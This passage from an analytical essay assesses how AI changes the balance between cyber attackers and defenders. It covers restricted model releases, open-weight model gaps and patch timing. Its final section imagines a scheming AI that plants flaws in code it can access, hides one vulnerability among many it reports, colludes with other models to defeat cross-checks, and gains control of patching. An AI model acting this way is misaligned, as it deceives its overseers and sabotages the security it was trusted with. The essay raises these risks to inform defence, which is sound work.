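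*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on December 5, describes a more difficult case. While testing unreleased models, each company separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before making the discovery public, and they did not name the algorithms or reveal their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use.

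The defenders were apparently first again, but this time the vulnerable product is already in wide use. Both companies now plan to switch their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027. Banks, hospitals and makers of household devices may take much longer. If the weaknesses affect encryption, switching will not protect messages that someone has already intercepted and stored. And if two companies could make such discoveries independently, a third might do so without telling anyone.

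### How access shapes the balance

A restricted release helps defenders only until attackers get an equally capable model. They might get one from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best of these, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber ability. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

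The size of the gap depends on the task. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, slightly better than Anthropic's Mythos 5. But CyberGym mostly tests whether a model can trigger a known flaw from a description, and Epoch AI considers it nearly saturated. On ExploitBench, which requires more complete exploits, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 78.0%. Someone who relies on open models is therefore furthest behind in turning a known bug into a successful attack.

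Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could write working exploits from Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users, at roughly $1,000 per exploit. An attacker with a weaker model can thus benefit from a defender's better one, because the patch points to the vulnerability the better model found.

Developers also lose control over an open-weight model once they release it. AISI points out that people can remove its safeguards and run copies where nobody can monitor them. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai at first limited access to selected security partners, so it too gave some defenders a head start. With closed models, safeguards that block attackers can also block honest security work. Anthropic now has three tiers of access for security professionals whose credentials it has checked.

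Delaying attackers' access to a model by six months is valuable if defenders can use the time, so Uren (2026) went too far in arguing in June that progress in open-weight models made the debate over restricting Mythos moot. Suppose defenders get a model six months before attackers have an equal one. If they need one month to find a flaw and three to get the fix installed, they finish two months early. If installation takes nine months, attackers have four months to use the flaw. Faster installation would then help far more than a better model, which might cut the time to find the flaw from a month to a week but would still leave attackers more than three months.

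The record of 2026 supports the assumption that AI gives attackers and defenders similar abilities. Where one side did better, it mostly depended on who had the best model, who found the flaw first and how quickly people could repair it. Firefox and HAWK show that an AI discovery isn't always a gain for attackers, but thousands of the open-source flaws AI has found are still unrepaired. The balance could also change. Epoch AI expects that if models like Mythos became widely available, patching would have to be much faster to prevent a big rise in successful attacks.

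### If the AI is the attacker

In most of these cases, people directed the AI, and the AI tried to do what they asked. A scheming AI would change both whether attackers or defenders get access first and how useful its help is.

Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start because Anthropic could decide who used its model, but it could not give them one over the model itself. If the newest model were hostile, it would have its full ability from the day its training finished, while developers who distrusted it would have to rely on an older one. The gap of several months that now favours defenders with closed models would then favour the attacker. The model might also already have permission to read and change the company's code, so it could plant a new flaw instead of searching for an old one.

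Mozilla benefited from Mythos Preview because the model reported what it found. A hostile model could report 270 flaws and withhold one, and its record would look just as good. People could catch some omissions by having models from several developers scan the same code. The result for curl is encouraging because a new, stronger model found almost nothing that the earlier tools had missed. But this check fails for flaws that only the strongest model can find, and it is weaker if the models collude.

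Some of the defenders' progress would still help, because a fix that works against a criminal also works against an AI, whatever the AI's goals. But an AI that needs only one way in could use any flaw that people had not yet repaired. Exploiting PHP took a rare skill that most attackers lacked, and the AI would not need to hire anyone who had it.

Because repair is slow, defenders may also be tempted to clear a backlog of thousands of flaws by letting AI write, test and approve the patches. This could remove their main disadvantage if the AI is trustworthy, but otherwise it would give the AI control over the code that is supposed to keep it out. Having people review every patch would bring back the delay.
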